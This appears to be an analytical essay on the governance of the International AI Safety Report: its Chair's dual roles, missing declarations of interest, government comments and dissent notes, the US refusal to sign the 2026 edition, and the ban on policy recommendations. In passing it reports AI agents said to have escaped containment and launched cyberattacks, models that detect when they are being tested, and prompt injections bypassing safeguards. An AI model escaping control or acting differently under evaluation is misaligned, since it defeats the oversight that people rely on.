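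There's no sign that this distorted the answer. In the November 2025 update, for instance, Bengio and colleagues reported that attackers using prompt injections, inputs designed to make a model ignore its restrictions, can still get past the safeguards of leading models about half the time if they try ten times. The figures came from AI developers, who have an incentive to report lower ones. The update also noted that success rates had been falling.

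Bengio tries to keep his roles apart by saying which one he is speaking in. In his February 2026 interview with Transformer, he discussed the Report's findings as its Chair. He then argued, speaking as a researcher, that an international agreement on AI is in countries' "rational interest", and compared it with the management of nuclear risks. He separated the roles less clearly when he said, while presenting the Report, that the slow progress in managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers", which is close to a demand for policy even though it doesn't recommend one.

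By autumn 2026 his public statements had become much stronger. On 16 September AFP (2026) published an interview with him under the headline "We're losing control". A week later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he told the Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat". He said that AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks in recent months, and that the companies "offer no convincing technical solutions" to the catastrophic risks they admit to. The speech's title and summary on his website call him a professor and don't mention the Report.

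In February, the 2026 edition had stated that current systems "lack the capabilities" to pose loss-of-control risks, although they were improving in relevant areas. The incidents Bengio described to the Council happened after the edition came out. The edition also defines loss of control narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, so an agent that breaks out of a test and is then shut down doesn't meet the definition. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that Bengio had suppressed his real opinion for the sake of the governments.

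The difficulty will come with the next edition, whose writers will have to judge whether the events of 2026 changed the evidence on loss of control. Bengio, who has the final say on their wording, has already told the Security Council what he thinks. He may well be right, but a government that would rather not act can now describe the chapter as his personal opinion, and a label such as "speaking as a researcher" won't do much to prevent that. His work as co-chair of the UN scientific panel makes this easier, since Xinhua quoted him in July warning of catastrophic harm in that role too.

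Choosing a Chair without opinions wouldn't solve the problem, because most scientists who know enough to lead the Report have taken a public position on AI risk. Narayanan's is as well known as Hinton's. A Chair's long public record at least lets readers see which way he might lean. But the Chair can't lose an argument inside the project unless he chooses to, whereas a senior adviser with strong views can. Either a co-chair with different views or a published list of the points on which the Chair had overruled his writers would change that, though a co-chair would slow decisions.

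### Declarations of interest

The 2024 rules require transparency about contributors' interests as a general principle, so the requirement didn't lapse with the first report. The editions list names and affiliations, but no published declarations of interest for the writers, the senior advisers or the Chair have been found.

An affiliation doesn't reveal shareholdings, consultancies, research grants or seats on advisory boards. Clare, one of the two lead writers in 2026, is listed simply as "Independent", so readers learn only that he had no institution to name. The first two reports listed Bengio's university and Mila, and the later ones added LawZero. None of them lists beside his name the advisory work for the Canadian and British governments that The Logic had reported, although it seems relevant to whether the report is independent of governments.

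The project sometimes notices such issues. The interim report has a note that Paul Christiano served as a senior adviser before he joined the US AI Safety Institute, and similar notes cover Pascale Fung, who went to Meta. In the recent publications, an asterisk marks sources from AI companies, so readers can tell when a company is the source of a claim about its own products. Readers have no equivalent way to tell which contributors receive money from a company, or from the few philanthropic funders that many AI safety organisations depend on.

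Declarations probably wouldn't reveal anything dramatic, since most would list university salaries and public research grants. But the 2026 edition had fewer than 60 writers and senior advisers, and the European Commission already publishes declarations for its own scientific panel, so collecting them would not be much work. Bengio appoints all of them, so he could make a declaration a condition of the job and publish his own first.

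## Government comments, recorded dissent and the American refusal to sign

A government that wants a change to the report can comment on a draft through its nominee on the panel, but the writers don't have to accept the comments. They also receive many comments from researchers, companies and civil society groups. A nominee whose comments are rejected may ask for a printed dissent note. The United States took a different course with the 2026 edition, commenting on drafts and then declining to sign the final version.

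### How a draft goes through review

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe two rounds of review. The writers first send early drafts to outside specialists, then send a consolidated draft to the panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. On this account, governments' nominees see the text only after specialists have read it, and at the same stage as organisations such as Microsoft and the Royal Society.

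In 2024, governments competed with fewer other groups for influence over the report. Bengio wrote in the interim report that he had intentionally excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest and had consulted only a handful of civil society organisations. After it was published, he invited both groups to submit evidence for the next edition. The mix of reviewers has changed since then, as the lists of contributors and acknowledgements show.

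| Credited with advice or comments | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 32 | 33 | 32 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| Companies | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| Other organisations | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Other individuals | 3 | 6 | 71 |

By this count, governments and international organisations supplied about half of the reviewers in May 2024, just under a third in January 2025 and less than a fifth in February 2026. (The last figure leaves out the United States, which commented but isn't on the list.) The count is crude because a company may have ten people read a draft and still appear once, and a ministry's complaint may worry the writers more than a professor's. But if an official calls a passage on cyberattacks alarmist, the writer can now compare that comment with security researchers' comments on the same passage. The drawback is that AI companies, whose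 conflicts of interest Bengio wanted to avoid in 2024, now comment on chapters about their own products.

### From a disagreement to a printed note

Under the UK government's 2024 rules, if panel members disagree, Bengio and the Secretariat try to bring them to a consensus after the panel has met. If that fails, Bengio decides the point. Members then receive a near-final version of the report, and anyone who still disagrees may have a differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

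Bengio decides before members can ask for a note, so a note can't delay the text. A member could still use the prospect of one to bargain, but the threat is fairly mild, since the worst outcome for Bengio is a published objection. The rules set no deadline or maximum length for a note, and don't require him to answer it. They also leave open who chooses between a footnote and an appendix. That choice affects how many people read the objection, since a footnote is on the same page as the disputed claim and an appendix comes at the end.

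A government has a better chance of influencing the wording while the writers are seeking consensus than through a dissent note. Suppose a draft calls the evidence on state-backed hacking "strong" and one member objects. The writers could keep the word and let the member dissent, or they could change it to "growing", which everyone accepts. The change would leave no trace in the published text. The number of dissent notes is therefore a poor measure of how much governments influence the wording, because a report might have none if the writers gave way every time.

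Disagreements can also go into the main text. The rules include a general principle that reports should acknowledge disagreement among experts and present the debate objectively. A nominee who can cite good research against a finding therefore has grounds to ask for a sentence in the relevant chapter, but can only ask for a note if their government merely dislikes the finding. This division is sensible, though it relies on the writers to tell the two cases apart.

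### What remains unpublished

The rules also call for a process that is "open and publicly known", subject to government confidentiality and security classification. The procedure itself meets this standard, at least for the first report. But no panel comments, replies from the writers, intermediate drafts or minutes of panel meetings are known to have been published. Outsiders therefore can't find out how many comments China sent, or whether the writers accepted British suggestions more often than Kenyan ones.

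Panel members have said little about this. The fullest account is from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's former member. Spain's member is Nuria Oliver, the director of the research institute ELLIS Alicante. Her colleague de Miguel (2024), in *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety*, described her job as providing "expert feedback" but also called her Spain's representative. De Miguel also wrote that the panel publishes the report, which gives its members a larger role than they have under the rules. The announcement was written before the first draft was finished, so it couldn't cover what Spain would ask for. No account has been found in which one of the report's writers describes a particular government's request.

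There are reasons to keep comments private while a draft is under review. An official may be willing to correct a claim about an attack on her country's networks only if her correction stays secret. If governments expected immediate publication, some would write their comments for the press at home. These reasons are much weaker once the edition is out. The Secretariat has already collated the comments, so it could publish them a few months later with a short reply to each, withholding anything classified. Readers could then check the claim that the writers had full discretion, for which they now have only Bengio's word.

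### The one known dissent

Seoighe is the only panel member known to have used the dissent procedure. Bengio printed two notes from him on a page headed "Differing views", near the end of the May 2024 interim report. Both carry the label "Ciarán Seoighe (Ireland)".

In the first note, which concerns tone, Seoighe called the text "excessively negative". He accepted that it described the future of AI as open, but feared that its language could make humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. He argued that such an impression would reduce the report's influence on policymakers.

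In the second note, he asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the supply of information, along with the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce the harms. He also wanted the report to discuss human rights assessments, which examine a system's likely effects on people's rights before anyone builds or deploys it. He considered their absence a significant omission.

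Neither note disputes a finding. Seoighe's first objection is about how ministers would react, and a senior official at a research funder may be a better judge of that than a computer scientist. The objection is still debatable, because the executive summary mentions possible gains in wellbeing, prosperity and science, and ends by stressing that societies and governments will decide how AI develops. Seoighe evidently thought the rest of the text outweighed these reassurances.

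The notes read like meeting minutes, with phrases such as "Noted concern" and "Requested that". It's unclear whether Seoighe wrote them or the Secretariat summarised what he had said. The label gives both a name and a country, so the objection could be that of one research manager or of the Irish state.

The interim report prints no reply to the objection from Seoighe, Ireland's member. Bengio's Chair's note, which comes just before the dissent page, doesn't mention him. Bengio regretted that lack of time had left many important issues uncovered or only briefly covered, and he wanted the next report to say more about the global divide in access to AI and about AI's environmental impact. He didn't include human rights assessments among his examples. He also wrote that a balanced discussion had been especially important to him, which may have been an indirect answer to the complaint about tone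 or just a general remark.

The dissent may have had some effect later. Seoighe said that later versions dealt with Ireland's concerns about human rights. Bengio also added a sentence to the opening pages of the January 2025 edition saying that AI, in most applications, helps people and organisations work more effectively. That would be a natural response to a complaint about gloom, but nothing published connects it with Seoighe. A year later, Bengio and colleagues left broader concerns such as human rights and fairness largely to other assessments, so any gain for Ireland on human rights may have been short-lived.

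Neither full edition lists a page of differing views in its contents. The rules also permit dissent in footnotes, which are easy to overlook in a document of more than 200 pages, but no dissenting footnote has come to light. Members may still have disagreed with parts of the report. The writers may have settled members' objections beforehand, or members may have decided that a note naming their country would cause more trouble at home than the disputed sentence.

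### Five disclaimers

Each of the longer reports and Key Updates opens with a disclaimer about whose views it represents. The wording stayed the same through the first three publications and changed in November 2025, a month after the description of the panel changed.

| Publication | Does it represent the views of the Chair, individual contributors or supporting governments? | Role of the panel, beyond advising the Chair | Countries that nominated members |
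|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | "does not represent" | no limit stated in the list of contributors | 30 |
| First full edition, January 2025 | "does not represent" | no limit stated in the list of contributors | 30 |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | "does not represent" | "technical feedback only" | 30 |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | "does not necessarily represent" | "technical feedback only" | 30 |
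| Second full edition, February 2026 | "does not necessarily represent" | "technical feedback only" | 29 |

The old disclaimer was hard to take literally. Bengio had the final say on the wording, so it would be very strange if the text represented none of his views. The word "necessarily", which Bengio used in the November update, fixes this but slightly weakens the protection for governments. A minister could previously cite a flat denial that the text represented any government's views, but can now say only that it might not represent her government's. No explanation of the change has been found. The simplest explanation is that somebody replaced an awkward sentence with a standard one.

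In October, Bengio introduced a sentence about technical feedback and another denying that the panel endorses any policy. The first probably matters more to governments. An official whose government opposes regulation can tell colleagues that she corrected some facts and committed the country to nothing. The two sentences would reassure other governments just as well as the United States, and there is no evidence that they were meant to keep American support. If they were, they failed within four months.

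The October update was also the first publication to leave the panel members' names out of its list of contributors and direct readers to a website instead. The first two reports listed each member on the opening pages with an employer and a country. For later texts, readers have to rely on web pages, which change. The February 2026 edition does print a list of the countries and organisations that nominated members.

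### The American refusal

Writing on the first full edition ended more than six weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, so the second was the first full edition his administration could review in draft.

The United States gave an early sign of trouble at the Paris summit of February 2025, when it refused to sign the final declaration. According to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*, the declaration called for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe, and Vice President Vance warned that regulation could "kill a transformative industry". The declaration was a political text, separate from the Report, which had come out in time for the summit. Refusing to sign the declaration did not imply rejecting the Report.

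Sayash Kapoor, one of the Report's writers, didn't treat Vance's speech as an attack on it. In a Princeton University article, he suggested that Vance was partly objecting to the idea that people have to shut AI down to make it safer. Kapoor regarded the Report as an evidence-based overview of the risks for countries that want to embrace AI. But he warned that companies would take greater risks if governments explicitly disavowed safety.

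The administration stayed in the project at that point and sent a new panel member, Abby Warren. The United States dropped off the list in the ten weeks or so before the February edition, unless the country count in the November update was out of date.

Harry Booth reported the refusal for TIME on the day the edition came out. *AI could reshape clinical trials and the business of pharma*, a TIME newsletter that summarised his article, reported that the administration had "declined to sign off" on the Report. Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to sign the final version and said it had provided feedback on earlier ones. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment, and no American official has publicly given a reason.

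The United States may have refused to sign because it disliked something in the text, or because it was avoiding international commitments in general. The second explanation is plausible, since the country left both the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. But it doesn't explain why the administration took part for most of a year and then stopped just before publication. The administration had already announced the climate withdrawal by the time of the Paris AI summit, and it still appointed a new panel member and commented on drafts after that.

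These facts may be explained by officials at the Department of Commerce handling the drafts as routine work, and someone more senior objecting once the question was whether America's name should appear. That would fit how the United States behaved later. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that it took part in a UN dialogue on AI "at the working level" in July 2026. Katie Strickland, an adviser at the White House science office, spoke there about adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty, while the EU's statement emphasised the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline. But this explanation is a guess about how one government works internally, and an objection to a specific finding could have produced the same sequence. No later American statement about the Report itself had come to light by early October 2026.

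The refusal had little visible effect on the edition, which appeared two weeks before the summit in India. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology remained on the writing team, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers. Bengio regretted losing the American government's support because he thought wider agreement around the world was better for understanding AI.

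The 2026 edition may also contain changes that the United States requested, if the writers accepted any of its comments before it refused to sign. Changes that corrected errors would be fine whoever requested them. But a government that can comment before deciding whether to sign gives up very little influence by refusing.

Readers would have learned more from a dissent note than from the refusal. If the United States had objected to the section on loss of control, for example, it could have identified the disputed claim and given its reasons in a footnote, and other scientists could have judged those reasons. Instead, readers know that the United States refused to sign but not whether it thought anything in the Report was wrong.

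### What it means to back the Report

Under the 2024 rules, nobody signs the Report, no government votes on it, and the panel's last formal step is the offer of a dissent note. TIME's newsletter described the second edition as "cosigned" by 30 governments and international organisations, including China, Britain and the EU, which suggests something like a treaty or a summit declaration. It also called the Report "intergovernmental", which is misleading because one government commissioned it and a single scientist decides its wording.

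The press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report is more carefully worded. It describes the Report as "backed by an Expert Advisory Panel" of members nominated by governments and international organisations, so the backing comes from the panel and only indirectly from the governments. Even this is slightly more than the edition itself supports, because the panel's stated role is to give technical feedback, and someone can give thorough feedback on a draft without backing the result.

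It isn't clear what the United States declined to sign. Most likely, the project asked each government whether it would be listed among the countries behind the panel, and the United States said no. Its disappearance from the list fits this. The 2026 edition may instead have had a formal sign-off under newer rules that the British government hasn't published, or Bengio may have used "sign" loosely to mean that the United States withdrew its nominee.

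If every government has to confirm its name on the list shortly before publication, the process includes a step that the 2024 rules don't mention, and each government can use that step to ask what will happen to a sentence it dislikes. If a government's name stays on the list unless it objects, it has less opportunity to bargain. The Secretariat could settle which procedure applies with a short public statement.

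Some governments support the Report more openly than others. The British and Indian ministers who wrote the 2026 forewords also supplied quotations for the press release. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, restated one of the Report's main messages, describing the world's frameworks for managing AI risk as immature and short of evidence. Each of the other 27 countries on the list only named a panel member and allowed the country's name to appear.

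For those 27, "backing" means that the government nominated somebody, the nominee had a chance to read and criticise the draft, and the government didn't remove its name afterwards. The disclaimer explicitly allows for any supporting government to disagree with the text, so China's backing, for instance, doesn't show that it accepts the Report's claims about loss of control or cyberattacks. Still, any of these governments could have left, as the United States did, so staying on the list is mild evidence that a government found the Report tolerable.

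This kind of backing is useful when officials from different countries need a common starting point. A Brazilian negotiator can cite a finding to a Chinese one and add that experts chosen by both their governments saw the draft. The Chinese negotiator can still dispute the finding, but can't easily dismiss the report as something his country had no part in. Since February 2026 this argument has worked less well with Americans, because their government took part and then declined to put its name to the report.

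### What a dissatisfied government can do

A government can comment on drafts through its nominee, and the nominee can ask for a dissent note, although the published basis for such notes is uncertain for reports after the first. The government can also send a different nominee, leave the seat empty, or withdraw its name. None of these steps lets it remove a finding or stop publication. Britain is the exception in practice, because it provides most of the Secretariat and could make the next edition very difficult to produce, though it has no more formal say over the wording than Rwanda.

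The American case supports the claim that governments have no veto. The government with the most important AI industry in the world declined to sign, and Bengio published anyway. The case is weaker evidence that he resists pressure on the text, unless the United States demanded a change and he refused. It may have declined to sign for reasons unrelated to the draft.

A threat to withdraw can still influence the wording because Bengio wants governments on the list. He would lose little if a small country left over a sentence that the evidence clearly supported. But if a major power read the near-final version and hinted that it might leave unless a paragraph on military uses of AI became vaguer, he would have to weigh that paragraph against the Report's claim to represent an internationally shared view. A writer who remembered what happened in 2026 could soften the paragraph in advance, even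 if no government made a threat.

The American departure has changed how much leverage the remaining countries gain by threatening to leave. Bengio has shown that an edition can appear without a major government and still attract attention, so the loss of most other members would now look survivable. But China has become harder to replace. The Report used to have the participation of both leading AI powers. If China also left, it would have neither, and governments in Asia and Africa might start to see it as a mainly European project. China therefore probably has more leverage over the next edition than it had over the last one, even if it never uses it.

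The project could reduce this leverage by recording participation separately from support. Each edition could list every government whose nominee received the consolidated draft, whether or not that government liked the result. A government could add a dissent note or state that it doesn't support the Report, but it couldn't remove its name from the list by withdrawing in the final weeks. Some governments might refuse to nominate anyone on those terms, but they would have to decide before reading the draft, when they couldn't yet trade their name for changes to the text.

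## The rule against policy recommendations

The general principles in the UK government's 2024 rules, which apply to every edition, require the Report to be "neutral on policy issues" and to make no policy recommendations. The government repeated the ban on recommendations on its page for the January 2025 edition. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues promised to make no "specific policy recommendations" and wrote in their conclusion that the Report is "not prescriptive about what should be done".

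The word "specific" slightly weakens the promise because it leaves room for general advice, which can still favor one side of a policy dispute. "Test models before you release them" isn't very specific, but a government that opposes mandatory testing wouldn't consider it neutral.

### Reasons for the rule

The British government published the rule without explaining it. The most obvious reason is that the governments behind the panel disagree about policy. The EU has a binding AI Act, while the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN, three of whose members nominate panellists, has issued voluntary guidance. If the writers endorsed either approach, governments that prefer the other would have a reason to reject the evidence along with the advice. Pouget and colleagues describe a shared, science-based picture as an important first step towards collective action among actors with different interests and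 values, and governments can share such a picture without agreeing on what to do about it.

Scientists also have no mandate to choose for voters. How much risk of a rare disaster a country should accept in return for faster growth or better medicine depends on what its people value. Voters can remove a minister who gets this wrong, but not Bengio or his writers. Bengio and colleagues accept this point, writing that acceptable levels of risk may differ between regions and that policymakers should be able to follow their own community's "unique values and needs".

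A third reason comes from the UN scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs and which also makes no recommendations. Mila says this was meant to keep the panel's work strictly evidence-based and prevent it from becoming politicised.

### Where the line falls

The 2026 chapter on risk management avoids giving advice partly through the way it arranges its material. Four tables list 37 practices in alphabetical order, from bug bounties (payments to people who find flaws) to whistleblower protection. A ranking by effectiveness would help a minister with a small budget more, but it would come close to advice, and the evidence for one is mostly missing. Four of the chapter's five sections end with "challenges for policymakers" instead of recommendations. The chapter phrases most of these challenges as open decisions, such as "whether or how" to fund measures that make society more resilient.

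Three passages show how well the rule works. The first is about incident reporting, which Bengio and colleagues define as systematically documenting and sharing cases in which AI has caused harm. They write that researchers and policymakers "have discussed" more systematic reporting as a possible way to set priorities among risks, promote trust and encourage responsible development. They are describing the idea here, since they attribute it to other people and don't claim that it works. But the sentence slightly favours reporting, because it lists several possible benefits and no drawbacks, such as the burden on small companies.

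The passage on layered safeguards comes closer to recommending a policy. A heading in the executive summary reads "Layering multiple approaches offers more robust risk management". The reasoning is that every known safeguard has flaws, so a developer who combines several independent ones will catch failures that get through any single layer. For example, if three safeguards each missed one attack in ten and failed independently, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. The extra layers would add nothing against a trick that defeated all of them. The International AI Safety Report compares the approach with using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infectious disease, and adds that it may be less effective against systemic risks.

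The heading makes a claim about what works, which evidence could refute. It becomes advice only for a reader who wants less risk and accepts the drawbacks. Elsewhere, the chapter mentions that filters need extra computing power and that stronger safeguards may make a system less useful. But the heading includes only the benefit, so it's easy to see why people read it as a recommendation.

The third passage is about open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs) anyone can download. For most of this section, Bengio and colleagues compare options. They set out seven levels of access, from models that users can't reach to fully open ones. They weigh the benefits of openness for research and for poorer countries against the dangers that users can strip out the safeguards and that developers can't recall a model after release. They also say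 it is an open question whether some of these models should face special requirements, such as more rigorous testing, or get special exemptions from regulation.

A few pages later, under "challenges for policymakers", they write that developers of these models "should not release models without evaluating risks", since the harm could be catastrophic. They want developers to use the methods established for closed models and do additional testing.

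That sentence is a recommendation, although it's aimed at developers rather than governments and depends on a goal that almost everyone shares. It answers the question about special requirements in favour of more testing, and a legislator who wanted to make such tests compulsory could quote it. It stayed in even though several panel members come from countries, including China, whose companies release open-weight models. Perhaps nobody checks the text against the rule word by word.

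Some of the chapter's terms also imply a view about policy. The chapter calls companies' weak incentives to prevent harm "market failures", the term economists use in the standard argument for government intervention. It also refers to a "funding gap" in societal resilience, which presupposes that there is a right amount to spend. To show how small the known sums are, it compares the UK AI Security Institute's grants of up to £4 million with the $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. However, it also cites a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation to causes that include AI resilience, and comparing two sums can't establish how much spending is enough.

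### Summaries and forewords

Many officials will read only a summary of the Report. IISD wrote in its summary that "the report recommends layering multiple approaches" and that it "calls for" stronger critical infrastructure, tools to detect AI-generated content and institutions able to respond to new threats. The Report's executive summary doesn't recommend or call for any of these. Bengio and colleagues wrote that layering can make systems more robust, and they gave the three items on IISD's list as examples of what resilience measures "include".

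The law firm Covington summarized the Report carefully on its blog, Inside Privacy. It told clients that the Report makes no specific policy recommendations and "points to the value of" layering, which is about as far as the text goes. But the rule doesn't govern how other people paraphrase the findings, and an official who opposes regulation and reads only IISD's version could reasonably conclude that the scientists had taken a side.

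The ministers who wrote forewords to the 2026 edition did state policy preferences. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, called "responsible openness" of AI models, fair access to computing power and data, and international cooperation "essential". The risk management chapter, by contrast, treats openness and international coordination as open questions. For example, it says that coordination has benefits but also limits national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with regulation and can mean long negotiations.

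Vaishnaw also presented "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to take a specific step, such as adding safeguards, once a model reaches a specific level of capability, as a practical way to reduce serious failures. The International AI Safety Report describes the effectiveness of the company frameworks built on these commitments as uncertain. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister, wrote more vaguely that a shared understanding of AI would "build trust, enable adoption", which assumes that wider adoption is the aim.

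The forewords carry the ministers' names, and the 2024 rules don't mention forewords, so the policy recommendations in them don't strictly break the rule. It is still odd to ban scientists from recommending policies in a document that opens with politicians doing so. The press release, which quotes both ministers, would have been a better place for their preferences.

### How much evidence is enough

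A more fundamental objection is that scientists can't keep values out of their conclusions even if they never mention policy, as the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. According to Rudner, how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should demand much more evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

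Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argued that it also affects earlier stages of research. In her main example, pathologists studying whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours makes excessive regulation more likely, while not counting them makes it more likely that a dangerous chemical stays in use. In Douglas's view, values can help decide how much evidence to demand but can't replace evidence.

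The evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, is the same problem from a government's side. Suppose a ministry has to decide whether to require extra safeguards on models that might help novices build biological weapons. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C* the cost of acting if it isn't, and *L* the extra loss from failing to act if it is. On average, acting is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

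*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the ministry should act once the danger is more likely than not. If failing to act would be 99 times as harmful, it should act once the probability exceeds 1%. The threshold also depends on how well the safeguards work. If they would prevent so little harm that *L* is only nine times *C*, it rises to 10%. Two governments could therefore accept the same estimate of *p* and reasonably choose opposite policies, because they disagree about how harmful each mistake would be.

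This would support the rule if the International AI Safety Report gave probabilities, because scientists could then estimate *p* and leave the costs to governments. But it rarely does. It describes risks in sentences, and whoever writes a sentence has to decide how much evidence is enough to support it. For example, the executive summary states flatly that current systems "lack the capabilities" to pose loss-of-control risks. The next sentence warns that some models can tell when they are being tested, so dangerous capabilities might go undetected. If the tests can miss such capabilities, the flat statement could be wrong, and the mistake would be serious. The writers may have judged that a false alarm would be worse, or they may just have wanted a short sentence. Either way, they made a choice that the evidence alone didn't settle.

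The wording of the dilemma can also favour one side. Bengio and colleagues name both mistakes, acting too early and acting too late. The UN panel's version, as Xinhua reported it, is that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, which leaves out the cost of acting too early. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, described that cost at a session on the Report during the India summit in February 2026, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). She said that badly targeted rules could slow innovation and give citizens a "false promise", because they would believe the government had protected them when it hadn't.

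### Stating the uncertainty

The German philosopher Gregor Betz defended neutrality against this objection in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He argued that scientists can hedge a hypothesis instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. They can give a range, state a condition or report only that something is possible, until the remaining claim is so secure that nobody would seriously doubt it, whatever the consequences of an error. Policymakers can then weigh the uncertainty themselves.

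Under Betz's advice, the statement on loss of control would become something like "Research published before December 2025 has not shown that any system has these capabilities, but some models can recognise tests." This is longer and duller than the original, but it's true whatever the reader thinks about false alarms. The International AI Safety Report often hedges in this way. On jobs, for example, it reports that early evidence shows no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in a few occupations. The 2024 rules also require reports to acknowledge the limits of the evidence.

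Rudner had anticipated part of this reply. A scientist who reports that the probability of a disaster is 5% has still accepted the hypothesis that 5% is the right figure. Betz can answer that the scientist should then hedge the figure too, but at some point the hedged claim stops being useful. Bengio and colleagues, for example, give an outlook for 2030 that covers everything from a plateau to dramatic acceleration, so a minister learns little from it about what to prepare for.

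Betz's reply works better for a single sentence than for a whole report. An executive summary is only a few pages long, so its writers have to choose which uncertainties to include. Leaving out a remote danger and frightening readers with it are both mistakes, and the writers can't determine which is worse by hedging. They can at least make such choices visible, for instance by stating what evidence would have changed a headline finding.

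### An arbiter of facts or a broker of options

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke described several roles for scientists who deal with policymakers. A science arbiter answers factual questions, such as whether an AI system can find flaws in software. An honest broker of policy alternatives sets out the available options and the likely results of each, so that decision-makers have more to choose from. An issue advocate argues for one option.

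The 2026 edition mostly acts as an arbiter, reporting what systems can do, how often safeguards fail and how certain the evidence is. It comes closer to the broker's role in the open-weight section, which compares levels of access, and in its discussion of international coordination. Its sentence about testing open-weight models before release is advocacy.

The economist Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the climate panel's working group on reducing emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch would take the broker's role further. In *Cartography of Pathways* (2015) they argued that scientists can't completely separate facts from values, and that policymakers can't settle on goals before they know what reaching them would involve. For instance, a government may want very safe AI until it learns that the necessary controls would cut off its universities' access to open-weight models. Edenhofer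 and Kowarsch therefore want scientists to map several routes, each with its value assumptions, costs and side effects. Policymakers would then choose among them or change their goals.

Bengio and colleagues provide part of such a map by presenting four OECD scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster improvement. The scenarios do not cover how governments might respond. To follow Edenhofer and Kowarsch, the writers would have to combine each scenario with possible policies. Three policies, such as voluntary company commitments, compulsory incident reporting and compulsory testing before release, would give twelve combinations. The writers could then assess which policies work in most of the scenarios and which work in only one.

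Bengio seems to want something like this. According to Digital Watch's summary of the February session, he suggested adding "policy options" to the Report, which would set out scientifically grounded choices and their likely consequences without prescribing any one of them. The summary also reports that Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the Report and a former White House science official, saw the same gap between evidence and legislation but stressed that the Report deliberately avoids prescribing policy.

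The proposal is compatible with the ban on recommendations, but it would make the broader promise of neutrality harder to keep, because somebody would have to choose which options to include. If the map included a pause in training the most powerful models, some governments would accuse the writers of promoting it, and if it didn't, some scientists would accuse them of hiding it. The map would also have large gaps for now. Bengio and colleagues consider it too early to assess in detail how new laws in the EU, South Korea and California affect the way companies manage risk.

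Contributors can also give advice elsewhere, under their own names. Lee Tiedrich, another senior adviser, did so in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), an OECD blog post written with Régis and Bérubé. The post restates the evidence dilemma, citing the Report, and argues that uncertainty is no reason to postpone decisions. It presents a guide that advises relying less on predicting probabilities and more on reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting how far harms spread and keeping the ability to adapt. A government that rejects this policy advice can still use the Report. The arrangement works less well for the Chair, whose own campaigning is much better known.

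### What the rule costs

The rule probably protects the writers' independence. A recommendation to license AI developers, for example, would give every government on the panel a reason to contest the wording, and some would make their support depend on it. Without recommendations, governments have less to fight over, though they can still argue about adjectives, headings and which topics to cover. The United States refused to sign the 2026 edition, which shows that a text without recommendations can still lose a government's support. But scientists can more easily win an argument over whether evidence is "growing" than one over whether to pass a law.

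The rule may let governments escape an assessment of their own policies. In its risk management chapter, the International AI Safety Report has a table comparing the safety frameworks of 12 named companies, with the risks each one covers and what the company promises to do at each level of danger. The report notes that the frameworks mostly lack explicit numerical risk thresholds and don't fully align with international standards, and it cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. It has no comparable table for governments. It criticises public institutions in general terms, noting that major laws take years to pass and that some institutions lack technical expertise, but it doesn't identify the laws or institutions it means.

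The rule doesn't require this difference in treatment. Whether a law has led companies to report more incidents is a factual question, which a scientist can answer without recommending that anyone copy or repeal the law. Timing was probably the better explanation in 2026, since most of the laws were very new, while companies had been publishing frameworks since 2023. The writers may also have been more comfortable evaluating companies than the governments that nominate the panel and host the Secretariat, though nothing published shows that they held back for this reason.

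The ban on recommendations is worth keeping, but the writers should read it narrowly. They could report which governments' measures have worked and compare policy options where the evidence allows, while leaving the choice to others. The next edition will be a better test than the last, because there should soon be some evidence of what the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has changed. Bengio and colleagues expected full enforcement of the code to begin in mid-2026. If the next edition again compares companies by name but doesn't assess how well governments' rules work, it will be harder to attribute that omission to a lack of data.

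## How the scope was set and narrowed

A government that can't change the Report's wording may still influence which subjects it covers. A panel member who wants a finding softened has to argue with scientists about the evidence, and may end up with a dissent note that draws attention to the finding. If the Report has no section on the subject, there is no finding to argue about, and the writers can truthfully say they had full discretion over everything they wrote.

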